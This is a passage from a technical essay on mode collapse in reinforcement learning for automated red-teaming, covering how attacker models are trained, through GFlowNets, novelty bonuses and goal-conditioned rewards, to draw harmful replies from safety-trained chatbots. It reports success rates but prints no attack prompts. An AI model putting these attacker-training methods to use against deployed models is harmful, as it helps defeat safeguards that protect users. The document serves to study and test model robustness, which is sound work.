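If all outcomes have the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the right-hand side is zero whatever the probabilities. A model that starts with a 60:40 split between two equally rewarded outcomes stays there. Expected reward alone produces drift only if some outcomes have lower rewards than others.

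So suppose two outcomes have a reward of 1 and a third has a reward of 0. Let b be the probability of the bad outcome. The average reward is 1 − b, so both good outcomes have an advantage of b, and

d/dt log(p_1/p_2) = b(p_1 − p_2).

The more frequent outcome does pull ahead, as Sinha and colleagues say. But the rate contains the factor b, and training drives b toward zero. From the same equations,

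db/dt = −b²[(1 − b)² + p_1² + p_2²],

so b eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The logarithm of the ratio then grows only like the logarithm of time, which makes the ratio itself grow as a power of time, in the long run roughly as its square root.

Dividing one rate by the other eliminates time and gives an exact relation. If τ is (p_1 − p_2)/(p_1 + p_2), then τ³/(1 − τ²)² is proportional to the odds of success, (1 − b)/b. Suppose the model starts with 30% and 20% on the good outcomes, a 60:40 split, and 50% on the bad one. The split becomes 83:17 when failures have fallen to 1%, and 93:7 at 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% takes nearly nine times as long as reaching 1%. If the advantages are divided by their standard deviation, as in GRPO, training follows the same path faster.

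Collapse therefore occurs in this model, but it is slow and still incomplete at any realistic stopping point. It is faster when rewards are unequal, though still not exponential. For two outcomes whose rewards differ by Δ, the ratio of the higher-reward outcome's probability to the other's eventually grows linearly with time, at a rate of 2Δ.

### Sampling noise and the penalty

In practice, training estimates the gradient from small groups of samples, which can make collapse much worse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies the same feedback in GRPO. It trains a simple model with three correct outputs among several incorrect ones, without a KL penalty, and tracks its exact probabilities. The model started with equal probabilities but still collapsed onto one correct output, and chance determined which one. A few extra samples of one output raised its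 probability above the others, and the drift toward frequent outputs then widened the gap.

The process is hard to reverse. With 16 samples per group, a kind of prompt with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about one group in 63. In the other groups it gets no direct reward, and it loses probability as the prompts that did appear gain some. This would explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs could settle on either number.

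The drift also depends on some samples failing. When every sample in a group succeeds, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so the group can't widen a gap. Lochab and colleagues express the drift as proportional to the advantage of a correct output, which shrinks as the success rate rises.

A KL penalty changes the outcome of training as well as its speed, because it changes the objective. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization as long as the objective remains expected reward, but with the penalty added, the objective is no longer expected reward alone. Each outcome's effective reward becomes h − β log(p_i/p_0i), where p_0i is its probability under the base model, so the effective reward falls as the outcome becomes more common than it was under the base model. In the example with two good outcomes, exact training has only one resting point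 where all probabilities are positive, and at that point the good outcomes keep their original 60:40 split for any β above zero.

Sinha and colleagues are right that the penalty has to be strong enough to matter. If β is tiny, the penalty only weakly corrects an early imbalance, and a run may stop long before the imbalance is undone. But their claim that collapse is inevitable is inaccurate. The claim in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty rules out collapse is also inaccurate, because the probabilities that the penalty preserves can be tiny.

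An experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggests that training can reduce the variety of outcomes much more than its objective requires. They built a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early on but ended by going almost exclusively to the first, even with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. If that bonus applied to whole paths, the best distribution would make all 42 successful paths equally likely and send 17% of attempts to the second end point. The rest of the lost variety would have to come from the training process. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome, which also changes the objective.

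### Collapse in trained attackers

The first experiment with a trained attacker already showed the effect of the KL penalty's strength. Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and also used Gopher as the attacker. Before any training, the attacker generated half a million questions, and the classifier labeled 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive. They then trained the attacker by maximum likelihood on the questions that had drawn those replies. Finally, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty that kept it close to the maximum-likelihood version.

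The penalty had a weight of 0.3, 0.35 or 0.4, and the reward had the remaining weight. At 0.3, the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the same unusual word. At 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those that people had written for an earlier dataset.

The form of the reward made the attacker more likely to concentrate on the highest-scoring questions. The reward was the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability that a reply was inoffensive, which has no upper limit. Suppose one question always gets a reply that scores 0.99 and another always gets one that scores 0.90. Taking the weights at face value, the optimum at a weight of 0.4 raises the probability of the first question relative to the second by a factor of about 32 over the starting model, and the optimum at 0.3 raises it by a factor of about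 215. The repeated word is therefore roughly what one would expect from this objective, although Perez and colleagues didn't test whether the attacker had reached its optimum. The same classifier supplied the reward and measured the success rate, so some of the 40% may be false alarms.

In Casper and colleagues' experiments, the attacker trained without a diversity term seems less likely to have found an optimum. They had added this term to the reward to favor varied prompts within each batch, and they removed it to test its importance. In their attack on GPT-2-xl, attackers trained with the full reward wrote prompts that led to toxic text 31% of the time on average. Without the diversity term, the attacker wrote repetitive prompts made up almost entirely of two words, and none of them led to toxic text. In the attack on GPT-3, the attacker trained without the term wrote the same prompt in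 61 of 100 samples.

The attacker trained without the diversity term ended with a success rate of zero, so it had not maximized the true rate of toxic text. It must have become stuck or exploited an error in the classifier that trained it, since Casper and colleagues measured success with a different classifier. The experiment shows that diversity can help an attacker find harmful prompts in the first place, a benefit the linear objective doesn't reflect. But removing the diversity term changed the whole course of training, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the objective's optimum from the effect of poor exploration. Casper and colleagues also saw some collapse with the term included.

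### Tava's reproduction

Most reports of collapse are side observations of this kind. Tava set out to reproduce one, the narrowing that Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues reported. Tava fixed the measure and the criterion before training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the tested model was Phi-4-mini, both openly available. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, with two updates of the attacker and one of the tested model per round.

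The measure is called attack diversity retention. At each checkpoint the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 behaviors that it didn't train on. For each behavior b, d_b is the spread (mean embedding distance) of the valid attacks. After u updates, retention is

Σ_b d_b(u)/Σ_b d_b(0),

where d_b(0) comes from the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that the attacks on the same behavior are as spread out as they were before training. To count as narrowing, retention and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, while attack success had to rise by at least ten percentage points and a few other conditions had to hold.

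None of the runs met the criterion after 4 or 8 rounds. All three met it after 12 rounds, with retention of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, and intervals that ended at or just below 0.70. Nearly identical attacks on the same behavior also rose from at most 4.5% of pairs to between 13% and 21%. Across the checkpoints, retention fell as success rose, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. Both also changed steadily with time, so the correlations don't show that one caused the other.

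Attack length is a confounder because longer texts tend to have closer embeddings, and average length roughly doubled in two of the runs. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. All three intervals lie below 1 but extend above 0.75, so none of these results meets the original criterion. The correction is incomplete because the longest group has no upper limit and contained nearly all the late attacks in the two runs where length grew most. In the other run, attacks became only 16% longer, yet retention was the lowest of the three, so length can't be the whole explanation.

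The stopping point is a weaker part of the design. Tava had planned more training but stopped after 12 rounds, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the intervals in all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22. Retention fluctuates, and in one run it had risen from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates, so stopping at a favorable moment could easily have helped the runs meet the criterion. But it is unlikely to explain a fall from 1 to about 0.62 in all three, because retention typically changed by only 0.04 to 0.06 between checkpoints.

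It is less clear what the fall implies about the objective. Tava had the tested model always choose its most probable next token, so at any given time each attack either always succeeded or always failed. With such scores and a fixed tested model, the optimal attacker would produce only successful attacks, in the same relative proportions as the untrained attacker. Its retention might still be below 1, because successful attacks are probably more alike than attacks in general. The untrained attackers' test samples contained only 20 successes in 624 attempts, too few to measure how much successful attacks on the same behavior vary.

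However, conditioning on success would not by itself explain the shift toward hypothetical framing. None of the 20 early successes used this framing, so its true share at that stage was probably no more than about 14%, but it accounted for 63% of successes at the end. The shift could have come from drift toward frequent attacks or from changes in the tested model, which learned to refuse the attacks that had worked earlier. Tava's second study compares possible causes directly.

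## Training the attacker to sample in proportion to harm

Under the policy gradient, a kind of prompt that the attacker rarely writes has little influence on training, however well it works. A different weight removes this handicap. Instead of the harm score, we can multiply each sampled prompt's gradient by its density ratio, p*(x)/p_g(x):

E_{p_g}[(p*(x)/p_g(x)) ∇ log p_g(x)] = Σ_x p_g(x) (p*(x)/p_g(x)) ∇ log p_g(x) = Σ_x p*(x) ∇ log p_g(x).

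The attacker's probability cancels, so the last sum is E_{p*}[∇ log p_g(x)], the likelihood gradient. Estimating it requires no samples from p*, only that p_g(x) be positive wherever p*(x) is, which is true of any language model.

When p* is the base model conditioned on harm, a developer can estimate this weight with Bayes' rule. The attacker from the comparison with a discriminator writes prompts in A 90% of the time and has almost stopped writing prompts in C and D. Its prompts get weights of 0.65 in A, 2.2 in B, 56 in C and 185 in D. A few rare samples with huge weights dominate the estimate, a problem Goodfellow also found with the loss that would turn an adversarial game into maximum likelihood. Practical methods limit these weights, which usually weakens the push toward rare prompts.

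### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward r(o) of each outcome o by the probability p_g(o) that the model currently gives it. An outcome is whatever the developer counts as one result, such as a molecule or a type of attack. The method holds this probability constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the probability would cancel inside the objective, E_{p_g}[r(o)/p_g(o)] = Σ r(o), which is the same for every model, so its gradient would be zero.

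With the denominator fixed, the expected gradient is

E_{p_g}[(r(o)/p_g(o)) ∇ log p_g(o)] = Σ_o r(o) ∇ log p_g(o) = S Σ_o (r(o)/S) ∇ log p_g(o),

where S is the sum of all rewards. This is the reweighting identity for the target r(o)/S, multiplied by the constant S. Inverse probability scaling is therefore maximum likelihood training toward a distribution proportional to reward.

The same result appears in Sinha and colleagues' convergence proof. In their model with one parameter z_i per outcome, z_i changes at the rate r_i − p_i S. As an outcome becomes rarer, this rate approaches r_i instead of zero, so a neglected outcome recovers. The proof follows a function of the parameters,

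log Σ_k exp(z_k) − Σ_k (r_k/S) z_k,

and shows that training always lowers it until the model matches the target. Since log p_k equals z_k minus the first term, the whole expression is −Σ (r_k/S) log p_k, the negative expected log-likelihood under the target.

This target differs from the base model conditioned on harm. If the outcomes are the example's four harmful regions and the rewards are their harm scores, A gets 28% of the probability, B and C get 27% each, and D gets 18%. C's share no longer depends on how rarely the base model writes it, but the shares still depend on the choice of outcomes, as they did with equal weight per category. Treating every prompt as its own outcome would avoid that choice, but the total reward would then be infinite unless the reward included a factor such as p_0(x).

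### Counting outcomes in small groups

A language model can compute the exact probability of one text, but an outcome such as "prompts from region C" covers too many texts to add up their probabilities. Sinha and colleagues therefore estimate p_g(o) by the outcome's frequency in the group of samples that GRPO already uses, with a floor ε to keep the divisor from becoming too small.

Suppose all 16 prompts in a group succeed, 14 from A and 2 from B. Ordinary GRPO gives every prompt an advantage of zero. With scaling, a reward of 1 for success becomes 16/14, or 1.14, for each prompt from A and 8 for each from B. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the prompts from A have advantages of −0.38 and those from B have advantages of +2.65, so the update corrects the imbalance.

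An outcome absent from the group gets no such correction. If an outcome appears k times in a group of G, each of its k samples receives rG/k, for a total of rG whatever k is. If it doesn't appear, it receives nothing. Its average weight is therefore r times the probability of appearing at least once, 1 − (1 − p)^G. For a common outcome this is close to r, the weight exact scaling would give. For a very rare one it is about rGp, which is still proportional to p and only G times the weight in the ordinary policy gradient. If the attacker writes C once in 10,000 prompts, groups of 16 give C about 0.16% of the weight that exact scaling would.

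Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on three families of puzzles with many correct answers. They could list every correct answer to each puzzle, so they measured coverage directly as the share of those answers that appeared in the trained model's samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
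| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

On the causal graphs, they also varied the group size and the floor. The share of answers found ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 settings, and the figure in the table is the highest. Groups of four barely improved on GRPO, which fits the argument about absent outcomes. But the share didn't rise steadily with group size. With a floor of 0.2, it was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for 32 and 42.2% for 64.

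In a drug-design task, scaling produced 1,580 distinct molecules above a strict threshold, compared with 418 for an established method. In the grid where GRPO had stopped reaching one of two equally rewarded end points, the model trained with scaling reached both, but it still used only a few of the paths to each. The method balances the outcomes the developer defined but does not increase variety within each one. A red-teaming attacker could likewise divide its attempts evenly among ten categories and write nearly the same prompt each time within a category.

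### Density instead of counts

Exact repeats are rare among texts and images, so a later extension replaces the count with a measure of crowding. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, represent each outcome in a group by an embedding y_i and compute

ρ_i = Σ_j exp(−‖y_i − y_j‖²/(2w²)),

where the width w determines how close two outcomes must be to count as neighbors. An isolated outcome has a ρ_i of about 1, and one of five near-copies has a ρ_i of about 5. The new reward is the old one divided by ρ_i.

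Shekhawat and colleagues prove that, if the density is known exactly, the update points from the current distribution toward the one proportional to reward. Estimating the density from a group introduces error, because a large w blurs it and a small w leaves too few neighbors to estimate it from. The shortage of neighbors becomes severe in high dimensions, and in their image experiment each embedding had 768 dimensions and each group only 64 images. They therefore present their evidence as an empirical approximation, not a general guarantee of convergence.

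In a navigation task, the reward had four equally high peaks. GRPO sent every attempt to one of them. With density scaling, each peak received between 23.6% and 25.8% of the attempts. A generative flow network, a kind of model designed to sample in proportion to reward, spread its attempts less evenly, with shares from 18.7% to 31.8%, but it matched the fine detail of the target better.

The second experiment trained a language model to rewrite prompts for an image generator. With a reward that required only a minimum match to the original request, the effective number of different images per 64 rose from 9.5 to 20.1 for one of the two models on ordinary captions. But the average match fell from 0.26 to 0.22, close to the minimum of 0.20, so some of the variety probably came from images that fit the request less well. The effective number also depended heavily on the width. In a separate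 comparison, it was 10.0 at a width of 10, 19.8 at 25 and 12.1 at 30. In red-teaming, the target would again depend on the embedding model.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, start from forward KL and face the same two obstacles: it needs samples from the target, and its weights grow without limit as the model's probability for a good output approaches zero. They instead compare the model with a target within each group of sampled outputs. The target gives each output a share proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a constant, and the loss is the squared difference between this share and the model's own. This keeps the weights bounded and stops the model from ignoring any high-reward output in the group, but outputs outside the group do not affect the loss.

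Li and colleagues also state that a perfect match makes the model sample in proportion to exp(r/α). This doesn't follow, because they calculate the model's shares from the average log-probability per token. If two equally rewarded texts have 10 and 20 tokens, and each token has probability 0.1, they count as a perfect match even though the texts' probabilities are 10^−10 and 10^−20. On optimization puzzles, the method scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, but this score doesn't measure how many kinds of solution the model finds.

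### Generative flow networks in red-teaming

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each object with probability proportional to a reward R(x). Lee and colleagues were the first to use one for red-teaming. If c(x, y) is the classifier's harm probability for response y to prompt x, their reward is

R(x) = exp((1/β) E_y[log c(x, y)]) · p_0(x)^(1/γ).

The first factor increases with the prompt's harmfulness, and the second increases with its probability under the reference model p_0. The constants β and γ set how sharply each factor varies between prompts. The starting model, also used as p_0, was GPT-2 fine-tuned on the 3,003 known toxic prompts, so the target distribution favors prompts that resemble these.

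If β and γ were both 1 and all responses to a prompt had the same score, R(x) would equal p_0(x)h(x), and the target would be p*. Lee and colleagues set γ to 1 but β to 0.1, which raises the harm factor to the tenth power. In the example, A's share of the target rises from 58.7% to 80.4%, and D's falls from 18.5% to 0.4%.

The average of logarithms also penalizes inconsistency. Suppose 60% of the responses to a prompt score 1 and the rest score 0.01. The prompt's harm score is about 0.6, but its harm factor is 10^−8, compared with 0.006 for a prompt whose responses all score 0.6. The target therefore gives almost no weight to prompts that draw harmful responses from the tested model only some of the time.

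### The trajectory-balance loss

To train the attacker toward this target, Lee and colleagues use a loss from *Trajectory balance* (2022). For a single prompt it is

L(x) = (log Z_θ + log p_g(x) − log R(x))².

The term log p_g(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities that the attacker assigns to the prompt's tokens, and log R(x) comes from the classifier and the reference model. The sum of R(x) over all prompts can't be calculated directly, so it is estimated by Z_θ, a single number learned along with the attacker. For objects that can be assembled in many different orders, such as molecules, the loss has another term for the order. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) explains that this term disappears when each object can be built in only one way, as with text that a model writes token by token.

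If the loss is zero for a prompt x, then p_g(x) = R(x)/Z_θ. If it is zero for every possible prompt, Z_θ must equal the sum of all rewards, Z, because the probabilities p_g(x) sum to one. The attacker then samples each prompt with probability R(x)/Z, so it covers the whole target.

The loss has to be zero on every possible prompt, because its average over the attacker's own prompts can be close to zero even when the attacker almost never samples one harmful region. Suppose the reward is simply R(x) = p_0(x)h(x), and the attacker writes a prompt from D only once in a million attempts but keeps the other harmful regions in proportion. Z_θ can then settle at 0.0132 instead of the correct 0.0162, which makes the loss zero on every prompt from A, B and C. The loss is about 150 on prompts from D, but the attacker writes them so rarely that its average loss is only 0.00015. A developer who watched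 this average would see nearly perfect training, even though D makes up 18.5% of the target and the attacker under-samples it by a factor of 185,000.

*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) gives a general version of this warning. It proves that the sum of forward and reverse KL is at most a constant times the square root of 2ML, where L is the average training loss and M measures how badly training under-samples the regions it should check. If a region receives a ten-thousandth of the samples it should, the loss must be ten thousand times smaller to give the same guarantee.

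### Why trajectory balance is not maximum likelihood

Reducing the loss changes the log-probability of each sampled prompt in proportion to a weight, log R(x) − log p_g(x) − log Z_θ. If Z_θ is correct, this weight equals log(p_R(x)/p_g(x)), where p_R(x) = R(x)/Z is the target distribution. Likelihood training on the attacker's samples would weight each prompt by the ratio p_R(x)/p_g(x) instead of its logarithm.

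| Density ratio p_R(x)/p_g(x) | Likelihood | Trajectory balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.6 |

The logarithm keeps the weights manageable and, unlike the adversarial game, strongly discourages prompts that the attacker writes too often. But a prompt that the attacker writes 10,000 times less often than it should gets only twice the weight of one it writes 100 times less often than it should.

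When the training prompts are fresh samples from the attacker, a standard calculation identifies the gradient:

E_{p_g}[log(p_R(x)/p_g(x)) ∇ log p_g(x)] = −∇ KL(p_g||p_R).

Trajectory balance then minimizes reverse KL. *Trajectory balance* proves that the expected gradients of the two objectives are equal up to a constant factor. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) adds that the two methods differ only in how they reduce noise in the gradient estimate when the order in which an object is assembled is fixed.

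Suppose again that the attacker has one parameter per region, writes a prompt from region B once in a million attempts, and samples the other regions in proportion to p*. The likelihood gradient on B's parameter is 0.22, while the reverse KL gradient is 0.000013, about the same as in the adversarial game. Both objectives have the same optimum, but training with reverse KL takes far longer to reach it.

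With γ = 1, minimizing KL(p_g||p_R) means maximizing the average log harm probability minus β KL(p_g||p_0). An attacker that trains only on its own fresh prompts is therefore doing reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and Lee and colleagues mention a similar equivalence in a footnote. In their puzzle experiments, Sinha and colleagues tested FlowRL, which adapts GFlowNets to reasoning models. Li and colleagues describe FlowRL as still minimizing reverse KL. It found 12.8%, 26.9% and 10.7% of the correct answers, no better overall than GRPO.

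### Replaying old prompts

GFlowNets can train on prompts from other sources without reweighting them. A reverse KL update on prompts drawn from another distribution, b, has to weight each prompt by p_g(x)/b(x). This weight is close to zero for an old prompt that the attacker has almost stopped writing. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) emphasizes that trajectory balance needs no such weight, because zero loss means the same thing wherever the prompt came from.

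Lee and colleagues take about half of each batch from a replay buffer, a store of earlier prompts with their rewards. The rest are new prompts, many of them sampled at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2. The temperature controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. At a temperature of 2, a token that is normally 10,000 times less likely than another is only 100 times less likely.

Replay can undo some forgetting. If the attacker writes prompts from D 185 times too rarely, each one has a weight of log 185, or 5.2. Without replay, the attacker trains on such a prompt only once in 1,000 samples. If D's prompts make up a tenth of the buffer, it trains on them about 50 times as often. But the buffer contains only prompts that the attacker has already written. A higher temperature helps it find new ones, though a new kind of attack may require many unlikely tokens in a row.

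### Maximum likelihood on the prompts found

GFlowNet training alone worked well on models without safety training but poorly on those with it. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, it raised the attacker's success rate only from 3.9% to 11.6%. The attacker can't have been close to its target distribution. With β = 0.1, a prompt that consistently scores 0.9 has a harm factor 3.5 billion times that of one that scores 0.1, so an attacker that matched the distribution would succeed on most attempts. Lee and colleagues suggest that rewards from a safety-trained model are too sparse. They also found that, depending on β, the attacker lost either most of its variety or most of its success.

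They therefore added a second stage. During GFlowNet training they save every prompt whose harm score is above 0.7 and whose log-probability under the reference model is above −100. They then return to the starting model and train it by maximum likelihood on the saved prompts. If q is the distribution of this collection, the gradient is

E_q[∇ log p_g(x)].

This is a true likelihood gradient, with real examples and no density ratios, but its target is q instead of p*.

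In the second stage, q gives equal weight to every saved prompt that passes the cutoff, even though under R(x) a prompt that scores 0.99 has 28 times the harm factor of one that scores 0.71. Large differences in probability under the reference model don't affect the weights either. However, the number of saved prompts from each region still depends on what the first-stage attacker tended to write. If it saved 9,000 prompts from A and 20 from C, the second stage would train the attacker to write prompts from C about 0.2% of the time. D would be excluded because its score of 0.60 is below the cutoff. A region with no saved prompts provides no gradient, although the attacker may generalize to prompts similar to those it has seen.

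The second stage made a large difference. The table shows the success rates of attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, and the range of rates when Lee and colleagues tried the same prompts on ten other models.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient with KL penalty | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| GFlowNet and maximum likelihood | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

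The policy gradient attacker wrote nearly the same prompt every time, which explains why its attacks either nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed. The two-stage attacker's prompts transfer much better, so they must exploit weaknesses that several models share. But transfer doesn't measure how much of the space of harmful prompts the attacker has missed for any one model.

Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage saved 9,021 prompts, under 3% of the roughly 320,000 the attacker wrote. The final attacker succeeded 62.7% of the time, with an average embedding distance of 0.68. When Lee and colleagues replaced the GFlowNet with reinforcement learning that rewards novelty, the first stage saved no prompts, so the second stage had none to train on.

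The second stage takes about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first. To attack a different model, a developer can rescore the saved prompts on that model and repeat only the second stage. On five other models, this succeeded much more often than direct transfer, but the new attacker still learns from prompts found by attacking the original model.

The method also works on newer models. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-1.7B to attack Gemma 3 4B. Fine-tuning on known attacks alone gave a success rate of 8%, and adding both stages gave 79%. The average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so the gain in success did not reduce variety. But Ozcam and colleagues still regard the similarity as too high, and they didn't test the two stages separately.

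### Stable-GFlowNet

Errors in the learned constant Z_θ can also distort training. If log Z_θ is too low by e, each update adds an upward push proportional to e to the probability of every prompt in the batch, even those the attacker already generates too often. These pushes cancel on average over fresh samples from the attacker, but a small batch leaves a noisy remainder. On replayed prompts, they don't cancel even on average. Because a replay buffer usually favors high-scoring prompts, an estimate that is too low can push the attacker toward successful prompts it has already found. Kwon and colleagues also attribute collapse onto narrow, high-reward regions to bad estimates of Z.

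The loss uses the log of the reward R(x), so a change in reward from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. Random variation in the tested model's responses and the classifier's scores can therefore produce large updates from meaningless differences between failed prompts.

Stable-GFlowNet removes Z_θ by comparing prompts in pairs. With f(x) = log p_g(x) − log R(x), the loss for a pair is

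(f(x_1) − f(x_2))².

Any constant cancels in the difference. For independent samples from the attacker, the expected loss is twice the variance of f, which is zero only if f is the same for all prompts, meaning p_g is proportional to R. On fresh samples, the expected gradient is still a multiple of the reverse KL gradient, because each prompt serves as a baseline for the other. The comparison makes training more stable, but it gives no extra weight to regions the attacker has missed.

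To deal with noise, Kwon and colleagues ignore pairs whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold of 0.5. They prove that the optimum stays the same if a chain of sufficiently different pairs connects all prompts. In the running example, with the harm score as the reward, the log rewards of all four harmful regions lie within 0.46 of one another, so the loss would never compare these regions directly. It could correct their proportions only by comparing them with low-scoring prompts, which a successful attacker generates less and less often. Actual rewards varied more than this, and even with a threshold of 1.0, fewer than 30% of the pairs dropped out and every batch remained connected.

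In the main comparison, both attackers were versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and each wrote 1,024 prompts against the chat version of the same model. Kwon and colleagues grouped the successful prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and counted the groups. The ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 93.8% of the time but produced only about 18 groups. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 92.6% of the time and produced 134. Its advantage was smaller under two other clustering methods, which found 4.5 and 5.9 times as many groups as for the ordinary GFlowNet.

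Their further experiments suggest where the gain came from:

| Version | Groups of successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, reward multiplied by p_0(x) | 14 |
| Ordinary loss, fluency filter instead of p_0(x) | 67 |
| Pairwise loss, fluency filter | 108 |
| Pairwise loss, fluency filter, noisy pairs removed | 121 |

The biggest step, from 14 to 67 groups, comes from replacing the p_0(x) factor with the filter that rejects prompts containing very improbable tokens. This changes the target, so part of the gain comes from the attacker no longer having to favor what the base model would write. The pairwise form is not essential, since replacing log Z_θ with a constant calculated from the batch gave 106 groups with the mean and 110 with the median. All three versions avoid having to learn Z, but only the pairwise form lets a developer discard noisy comparisons.

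A separate test gives better evidence of wider coverage than the group counts, which depend on the similarity threshold. Kwon and colleagues trained a separate copy of the tested model to refuse each attacker's prompts. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded 22.5% of the time on the copy trained against the ordinary GFlowNet, while the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.03% of the time on the copy trained against Stable-GFlowNet. Stable-GFlowNet had evidently reached most of what the other attacker could find and much more. However, the classifier put none of either attacker's successful attacks in its sex-crimes category.

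## Rewarding novelty and changing the tested model

A discriminator gives lower scores to the kinds of prompts the generator produces too often, but a harm score stays the same however often the attacker repeats itself. Developers can restore some of this feedback by lowering the reward for prompts that resemble earlier ones, or by retraining the tested model to refuse what the attacker has already found. Neither method needs examples from p*. However, these methods compare the attacker's prompts with its earlier prompts or with a list of categories, rather than with p* as a discriminator does, so they spread the prompts over something other than p*.

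### Novelty bonuses

Hong and colleagues start from the usual objective, the harm score minus a KL penalty, and add an entropy bonus and two novelty bonuses. The novelty bonuses compare each prompt with every prompt the attacker has written since training began. One falls as more of the prompt's word sequences appear in earlier prompts. The other uses embeddings:

B(x) = −Σ_{x'} cos(φ(x), φ(x')),

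where φ(x) is the embedding of x, cos is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over the earlier prompts x'. An attacker that keeps writing the same successful prompt earns less and less for it.

To see the effect of a simplified novelty bonus, suppose the reward for a prompt in the running example is its harm score minus λ times the share of all earlier prompts that came from the same region, with no KL or entropy term. The attacker shifts toward the region with the highest reward until every region it uses gives the same reward. The table shows each region's resulting share of the prompts.

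| Region | p* | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 67% | 36% | 26% |
| B | 22% | 17% | 31% | 25% |
| C | 0.6% | 17% | 31% | 25% |
| D | 18% | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| E (harmless) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

C gets as much as B because it no longer matters how often the base model writes each kind of prompt. With λ = 0.1, D disappears, since the reward for even a completely new prompt from D is only 0.60, while the reward in the other harmful regions is still 0.88. With λ = 5, D is close to its share of p*, but some of the prompts are harmless. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to tune the bonus weights, and that the right values may depend on the model or the task.

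The example also assumes that the attacker finds every region. Even a large bonus for C has no effect until the attacker writes a prompt from C.

The embedding bonus is also a crude measure of novelty. If all embeddings have the same length, it compares a new prompt only with the average of the earlier embeddings. Suppose half of the earlier prompts share one embedding and the other half share another, at right angles to the first. An exact repeat of either kind has an average similarity of 0.5 to the earlier prompts, while a new prompt halfway between them has an average similarity of 0.71, so the formula penalizes the new prompt more than the repeat. The word-sequence bonus partly makes up for this because it penalizes exact repeats heavily.

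Hong and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model as the attacker. In one task, it had to extend film reviews so that another GPT-2 would continue them with toxic text. The novelty bonuses made its prompts much more varied without reducing its success. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the bonuses increased both variety and success. Neither a stronger KL penalty nor a higher sampling temperature achieved this combination, and the entropy bonus alone added little variety, so comparing new prompts with earlier ones evidently helps more than adding randomness.

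Other teams have had less success with the method. When Beutel and colleagues used it against GPT-4 Turbo, the attacks were somewhat more varied than with plain reinforcement learning but looked fairly uniform to a human reader. Yun and colleagues tried an embedding-based version, and their published examples all concern weaknesses in computer networks and fall into a single hazard category. An attacker can apparently write prompts with different embeddings without changing the subject. However, both teams were testing the method as a baseline for their own, and poorly tuned weights may explain some of the difference.

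### Goals chosen in advance

Beutel and colleagues choose goals for the attacker before they train it. A language model writes the goals, or extracts them from a dataset of attacks that people have tried, and turns each one into a yes-or-no question about the tested model's response. The attacker receives one goal at a time, and its reward depends partly on a judge's answer to that goal's question. The reward also favors attacks that stay close to an example written for the goal. Since the examples differ, this discourages the attacker from using one prompt for every goal.

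The attacker could still use the same style for every goal. It therefore makes several attempts at each goal, five during training, and from the second attempt on, the reward includes the factor

1 − max_t sim(x, x_t),

where the x_t are its earlier attempts at that goal and sim is the similarity of two embeddings. Only the closest earlier attempt counts, so an exact repeat always earns the minimum. In one version, Beutel and colleagues first remove from each embedding the directions that represent the goals in the batch. What remains mostly reflects style, and two attacks that differ only in subject count as nearly identical. They multiply the parts of the reward together, so novelty can't compensate for failure.

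The next table shows their results against GPT-4 Turbo on 654 goals held out of training. Diversity is based on embedding similarity, and higher values mean more varied attacks. They measured general success with OpenAI's moderation classifier, and success at each goal with the question written for that goal.

| Attacker | Diversity | General success | Success at the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
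| Untrained, one example | 0.24 | 1% | not given |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 96% | 0% |
| Novelty bonuses | 0.08 | 69% | 1% |
| Goals, trained on single attempts | 0.11 | 89% | 15% |
| Goals, trained on repeated attempts | 0.15 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, novelty in style only | 0.14 | 79% | 3% |

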